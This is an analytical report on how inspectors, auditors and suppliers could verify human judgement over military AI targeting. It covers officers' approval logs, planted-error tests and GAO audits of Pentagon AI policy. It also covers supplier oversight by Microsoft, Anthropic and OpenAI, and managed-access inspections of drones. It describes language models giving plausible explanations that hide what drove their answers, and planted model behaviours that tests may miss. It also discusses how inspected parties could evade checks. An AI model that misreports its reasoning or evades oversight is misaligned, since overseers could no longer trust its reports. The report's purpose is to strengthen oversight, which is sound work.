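To assess judgement, an inspector needs to know what the officer could have decided differently, and on what information. That requires at least the following:

- The information on the screen, including the date of each image and report, and every warning.
- What the officer opened, and for how long, as well as relevant material that was available but unopened.
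- The officer's own assessment before the model's suggestion appeared, at least for a sample of cases.
- The alternatives on offer, such as waiting, asking for a new image or choosing another weapon, and whether the officer had the authority to take them.
- The suggestions that the same officer and unit had rejected, with reasons.
- What the attack hit, once anyone knows.

For the school in Minab, the dates alone might have been decisive. An approval screen that showed "image from 2013" beside the target would have given the officer a reason to stop, and would later have proved that the officer had been shown the date.

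The time an officer spends on a decision is easy to record but hard to interpret. An experienced officer may need ten seconds to recognise a tank in open desert, while another may leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read a five-page intelligence summary in 20 seconds. If the software requires a written reason for every approval, officers will soon paste the same sentence into all of them. Requiring reasons only for dismissed warnings and a few random approvals would produce fewer but better explanations.

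The record should include the outcome of each decision, because nobody can learn from a log without knowing which decisions were mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He added that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Whether that helps depends on what the AI checks against, since comparing an old entry with a copy of itself will confirm the entry even if it is out of date.

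### When the unit that rejects most is the worst

Rejection rates can help an inspector decide which unit to visit, but they can be a very misleading measure of officers' judgement. Suppose three units each receive 1,000 suggestions. Officers in Units A and B are equally careful, rejecting 80% of wrong suggestions and 1% of correct ones. Unit A works in difficult terrain, where 10% of suggestions are wrong, and Unit B works in easy terrain, where 1% are wrong. Officers in Unit C work in the same terrain as Unit A but have heard that inspectors watch the rejection rate, so they reject 9% of suggestions without looking at them.

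| Unit | Wrong suggestions received | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Rejection rate | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 9 | 8.9% | 20 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 10 | 1.8% | 2 |
| C | 100 | 9 | 81 | 9.0% | 91 |

Unit C approves 91 wrong suggestions and Unit B only two, even though Unit C has the highest rejection rate and Unit B the lowest. An inspector who demanded a minimum rejection rate would punish the units with the best models and encourage the others to behave like Unit C.

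To measure the share of wrong suggestions that officers catch, the inspector needs to know which suggestions were wrong. In airport security, software adds false images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real luggage, and supervisors count how many the screeners notice. A force could plant wrong suggestions in the same way, with a block to stop any of them from leading to an attack. Ten planted errors per unit would be enough to tell Unit A from Unit C, since Unit A would catch about eight and Unit C about one.

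Commanders would reasonably object to showing staff false targets during a battle. They could limit the practice to quiet periods or to exercises that use the same screens, but staff might then be more alert than usual. The planted errors also have to be about as rare as real ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As a model makes fewer errors, officers will probably catch a smaller share of them.

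### What the model's log leaves out

A learned system's log stores inputs and outputs, such as a picture and a score of 0.93 for "armoured vehicle", but not the reason for the score.

Investigators can still experiment on the model if the force has kept the exact weights and inputs. They can run the same picture again to confirm the score, then cover parts of the picture and see what changes. If the score falls from 0.93 to 0.41 when they cover a roof rack, that is evidence that the rack contributed to the original score. Investigators can't test a human decision this way, since they can't put the crew of the Vincennes through the same four minutes again. But they learn only about the changes they try, and covering part of a picture creates an unusual input, which may itself affect the model's output.

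Language models complicate this because the explanations they give on request may have little to do with how they reached their answers. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons for choosing it. Of 426 explanations for these biased answers, only one mentioned the pattern. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is somewhat better evidence, but it isn't reliable either. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added hints to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using them about a quarter of the time. Newer models have replaced these and the rates will have changed, so an inspector would need to measure them for the model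 in question before relying on its explanations.

Suppose investigators suspected that a language model had dropped the warning about the Minab entry from a summary. Asking the model why would be nearly useless. Instead, they should run it 100 times on the original documents and instructions, because its output can vary, and count the summaries that omit the warning. If 40 did, the fault would be a recurring one that might have affected other targets. If none did, they should check whether the original documents contained the warning. The test requires the version of the model used at the time and the full text it received, including anything the software added to the officer's question. New models reach the Pentagon's users within 30 days of release, so that version may soon be out of service, and someone has to keep a copy.

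Human explanations deserve similar caution. The sailors who remembered a descending aircraft were probably sincere, and an officer who approved a target in 20 seconds may sincerely remember weighing the decision. Notes made before anyone knew the result are better evidence than interviews afterwards.

### Testing the records themselves

Releasing the Minab file to investigators outside the chain of command would settle what happened there, but not whether records can reveal human judgement in general. An exercise could test that more directly. Targeting teams would work through realistic files containing planted errors. Half the teams would have the time and authority to check each file, while the others would get so many files that they could do little more than approve them. Independent assessors would then try to tell from the records alone which kind of team had produced each one.

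If the assessors identified 80% of the teams correctly, 20 teams would normally be enough to show that they were not guessing. The organisers should not tell the assessors which targets turned out to be wrong, because people tend to judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. The organisers should also repeat the exercise with teams that are trying to make careless work look careful, as Unit C did. If the assessors could identify only the honest teams correctly, they would be of some use to a ministry auditing its own staff, but of very little use to a treaty body.

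The organisers could also vary what the records contain. One group of assessors might get approvals and their times, a second might also get recordings of the operators' screens, and a third might get the results of tests with planted errors. If the second group did no better than the first, forces could avoid storing large amounts of sensitive video. If only the third group succeeded, records of ordinary work would not be enough to verify compliance with a rule requiring human judgement, and forces would need to regularly test the people exercising that judgement.

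## Will inspectors get access, staff and time?

Hidden test sets, sampled records and planted errors are of little use unless someone has the right to demand them and enough time to study the results. In 2025 the Pentagon ordered its central testing office to cut about half its staff, and the Geneva drafts on autonomous weapons would give outsiders no right to inspect. Much of the checking would therefore fall to government auditors, software suppliers and, if a treaty ever allowed it, foreign inspectors. Auditors have had the most success, but their work is slow and covers few systems.

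### Ten projects out of 378

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 is the fullest outside account of whether the Pentagon follows its own AI policy. The request came in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill, and the work took just over two years. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and the agencies for military intelligence, satellite imagery and threat reduction. Each answered questions about one AI project. Some projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions.

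The auditors checked the projects against the six tenets that the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued in 2021. The tenets have less force than a directive. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The answers below come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

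| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has the component set up an oversight body, or begun to? | Nine had |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | Seven had |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four respondents said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six had, four had not |

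The components evidently found it easier to set up committees than to write the tenets into system requirements. Requirements matter more to an inspector because testers measure a system against them. If a target-recognition project isn't required to record how the system reached each result, no tester will fail it for keeping no record. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which makes the three "don't know" answers less alarming. But engineers should plan from the start for the logs and data links that monitoring needs.

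The Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from across the department are supposed to solve such problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its organisers were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four components told the auditors that the council could have helped with problems they had during those months. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force had trouble finding out what other components were doing when it was building its own oversight. The council now meets again, but it has no charter and could lapse again.

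The department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, including one for an ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. If the three staff each worked 220 days a year and only reviewed the department's 378 reported uses of AI, they would have less than two days a year for each use. Ten staff would have nearly six. In practice the division mostly writes guidance and tools for the components to apply, but 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished in April 2026.

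The reorganisation also affects the division's independence. Since August 2025, the AI office that contains the division has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, instead of the Deputy Secretary. Michael also led the department's negotiations with Anthropic, so the people who promote responsible use now work for an official whose job includes getting the military more AI.

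Even the military services had trouble with access. The Marine Corps told the auditors that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with the division's staff shortage. The department agreed by email to do both. NPR reports that it had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after publication. The department's response to an older recommendation, to set a timetable for defining its AI workforce, gives more reason to doubt that it will follow through. It sent a plan in August 2024 but had provided nothing further by September 2025.

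Ten projects cannot show how common these problems are, as GAO cautions. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten at random, finding four with no matching requirements would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%. The answers also came from people involved in the projects, who had reasons to make them look good. A survey also cannot establish how a system behaves.

The survey closed on 14 August 2025, 14 months before the report appeared, although the auditors updated their project summaries until March 2026. If the Pentagon adopts new commercial models within 30 days of release, as its January 2026 strategy requires, the models in use could change several times while auditors are writing a report. Such reports are better suited to checking processes than to checking what a particular model does.

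### What Congress can demand

The Pentagon also has an inspector general, who works inside the department but reports to Congress as well. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2025) made two recommendations. By publication, the AI office had completed one and accepted the other. The evaluation covered how the office manages and buys AI, rather than whether fielded weapons are used within the rules.

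Congress's auditors can see classified material. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), they reviewed a classified list of more than 200 Pentagon AI activities with officials and chose four to study closely. They found that the Pentagon did not systematically collect lessons from its purchases, such as lessons about contract terms on data rights and testing. Those terms determine what an inspector can obtain later. If a contract leaves the logs and model weights with the supplier, an auditor entitled to everything the government holds may still not get them.

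Legislators can write reporting duties into the annual defence act. The act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The act for fiscal 2026 requires notice of waivers and orders the department to form a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027. The committees should therefore know much more than the public, which still has little beyond a spokesperson's statement from 2019.

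A single legislator has far less power. On 6 July 2026 Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about its new agreements with eight AI companies. She asked for the full terms, and asked how the department decides what level of human judgement is "appropriate" and how it validates AI-generated targeting information. She gave Hegseth two weeks to reply but could not compel an answer. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls them.

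The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The government had heavily redacted many of them.

### What Microsoft could see of an Israeli intelligence unit

Suppliers sometimes act as inspectors because they have set conditions on a sale. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, stored recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their sources said the unit had used them to help choose bombing targets. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. That May, the company had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but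 it had acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again. The reviewers did not open the unit's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Instead, they examined the company's own financial records, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

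Business records were useful here because storing millions of calls takes a huge amount of space. They would probably not have revealed that an analyst had used one recording to select one target. Microsoft also acted only after journalists' sources explained what the storage was for. By then, The Guardian reported, the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data centre. A supplier that ends its own part in a breach cannot stop the customer from continuing with another company.

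### Anthropic's two limits

American forces run some AI models on classified networks, where suppliers may see even less. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

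Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down after providing it to the department or a contractor. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring cannot block anything. The company would normally learn of a breach only from the customer, a contractor or the press.

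A government auditor with the right clearance could presumably still use those risk scores to decide which sessions to examine. Congress would need to make sure that the department kept the scores and that auditors could see the prompts behind them.

The Pentagon objected to the limits mainly because it did not want to give a company a veto over operations. Officials and officers answer for military decisions in a way that a supplier does not. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department called for authorisation in real time, which few commanders would accept in a battle. He also feared that the company could disable the model during a war, and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that forces face operational uncertainty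 if a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful uses.

Some critics of military AI share part of this objection. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, finds it worrying that private corporations make decisions in war that are ultimately the obligations of states.

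Two courts have ruled on the Pentagon's actions under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the government had not rebutted evidence that Anthropic lacked access to deployed models, and that the company had told the department it did not object to the operation abroad.

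On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant and that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The dissenting judge thought the law covered deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

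The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it. If those tests cannot rule out a planted behaviour, as the government argues, a foreign inspector with a few days and less access would be even less likely to do so. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge at the appeal hearing called Claude "a fundamental black box". But Lin found no explanation in the record of why the tests would miss hidden biases.

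### The terms other companies accepted

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. DW reports that the department described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". According to Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, Google's terms reportedly allow "any lawful government purpose". Under wording like this, the supplier has no rule of its own to check, and government lawyers decide what is lawful.

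OpenAI claims to have kept more control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes running the company's model in the cloud with its own safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that look for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military's users. OpenAI expects this arrangement to let it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits, and it could end the contract if somebody did.

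The contract wording that OpenAI published bars the military from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 permits some weapons to attack without an operator's command, so the clause might not cover those weapons. OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need the model on board. Some weapons would not need it on board, since a program in a distant data centre could radio attack orders to a drone.

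Outsiders cannot examine how OpenAI's oversight works, because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the contract that The Intercept obtained. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, though as of September the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks. Another document described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon call it a draft and deny that the final agreement contains the phrase. It would help an auditor to establish first which contract is in force.

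A White House memorandum in June restricted suppliers' power to modify AI systems. OpenAI described its terms before then, so it is unclear whether it can still tighten a classifier on its own initiative.

| Supplier | What it could see | What it could do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in its 2025 review | Its own business records, but not the customer's files | Disable particular services |
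| Anthropic, after handing over a model | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Object, or withhold later versions |
| OpenAI, by its own account | Whatever its classifiers and cleared staff detect | Adjust its safeguards or end the contract |

OpenAI's arrangement is the most promising of these for verification, if it works as described. But a supplier has a commercial reason not to check too closely, since each of the original 2025 agreements was worth up to $200 million. Khlaaf would rather have independent experts assess the risks than rely on the companies that sell the models.

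### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

Foreign inspectors have no right to examine another state's military AI. If states ever granted one, they would probably borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has detailed rules, known as managed access, for protecting secrets during a visit. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present, and may ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

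Britain and Norway tried a similar approach with nuclear warheads in a joint project that began in 2007. They built an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only whether the object has passed. Both sides could examine the device's design but not the measurement.

An inspection of armed drones could use the same idea. The inspector would choose ten drones at random from a fleet of 500, and the host would cover their cameras and radios. A device that both sides had built would hash the software that controls the trigger, and show a green light if the hash was on the approved list. The host would never hand over the model's weights. If 25 of the 500 drones carried altered software, checking ten would give about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Checking about 55 would raise the chance to 95%.

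Negotiators could not copy the chemical rules unchanged, however, because logging off a computer could hide what an AI inspector had come to see. It seldom prevents a chemist from testing for nerve agent.

The timetable for chemical inspections would cause even more problems. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the disputed site. Traces of a chemical can survive a hurried clean-up, but if replacing a drone's software takes ten minutes, technicians working around the clock on one drone at a time could restore the approved version on all 500 in 83 hours. Inspectors would need a record that the host could not erase, such as the permanent list of installed versions that protected hardware could keep.

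### A right that no state has used

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. On paper this is one of the strongest inspection rights in arms control, but no state has used it since the treaty took effect in 1997.

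Members have suspected breaches, and the United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of them. In 2021, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 states used the treaty's procedure for putting formal questions to Russia instead of demanding an inspection. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and appears to clear the accused, who may then demand an inspection in return. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but its disuse doesn't show how much.

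Accusing a state of a violation would be riskier with AI, because a guilty state could quickly change its software to look innocent. Routine visits would be easier to request, since they imply no accusation. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each, and they carried out 328 in all. But they paused the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, although the treaty lasted almost six more years. Inspectors of military AI would need a way to preserve evidence during a similar interruption.

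### How long preparation would take

After states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, a preparatory commission spent four years recruiting and training inspectors and agreeing on equipment and procedures. Britain had already begun practice inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s. AI inspectors would have less to build on. In a study of nuclear verification, Baker calls for secure, affordable ways to check hardware while protecting secrets, and for an early, incomplete inspection system that states could strengthen when they had the will. Baker was thinking mainly of large computing centres, which are much easier to find than drones. Mittelsteadt expects redesigning existing weapons for inspection to take years too.

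The number of staff would depend mainly on how much software they had to review. As an invented example, suppose 40 states each field five types of armed drone and update each type four times a year, producing 800 versions a year. If each version took three reviewers three months, the inspectorate would need 600 reviewers, more than the chemical weapons organisation's entire staff of about 500. If automated tests cut the three months to three days, 33 reviewers would be enough, though they would learn less about each version. If inspectors fully reviewed only the versions that changed the code controlling the trigger, and those were one in ten, they would need 60 reviewers.

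### What would settle the question

A larger audit would show how widely the Pentagon follows its own policy. If GAO audited 100 of the 378 AI uses, chosen at random, it could estimate the share with a given fault to within about eight percentage points. If each use took one auditor two weeks, five auditors could finish in a year. They should ask to see the requirements, the latest test report and a month of monitoring logs, instead of asking officials whether these exist. They should also report how many of these requests are refused.

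Suppliers' oversight would need to be tested on the classified network itself. Without warning the supplier, government staff could submit harmless requests that imitated forbidden uses and count how many it noticed. If OpenAI's classifiers and engineers caught 45 out of 50, they would be a worthwhile check on the military's use of its models, but if they caught only five, the contract's limits would depend almost entirely on the military's honesty.

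Two allied states could test managed access in a practice inspection. The host would plant a violation in a few drones, such as software that lets the mission computer fire, and choose a harmless secret to protect, such as the range at which the drones' recogniser works. The organisers would then check whether the inspectors had found the violation and whether they had learned the secret. They should repeat the exercise with five days' notice and a host that was trying to cheat. If inspectors could find the violation only by learning the secret, rivals would have good reason to keep them out.
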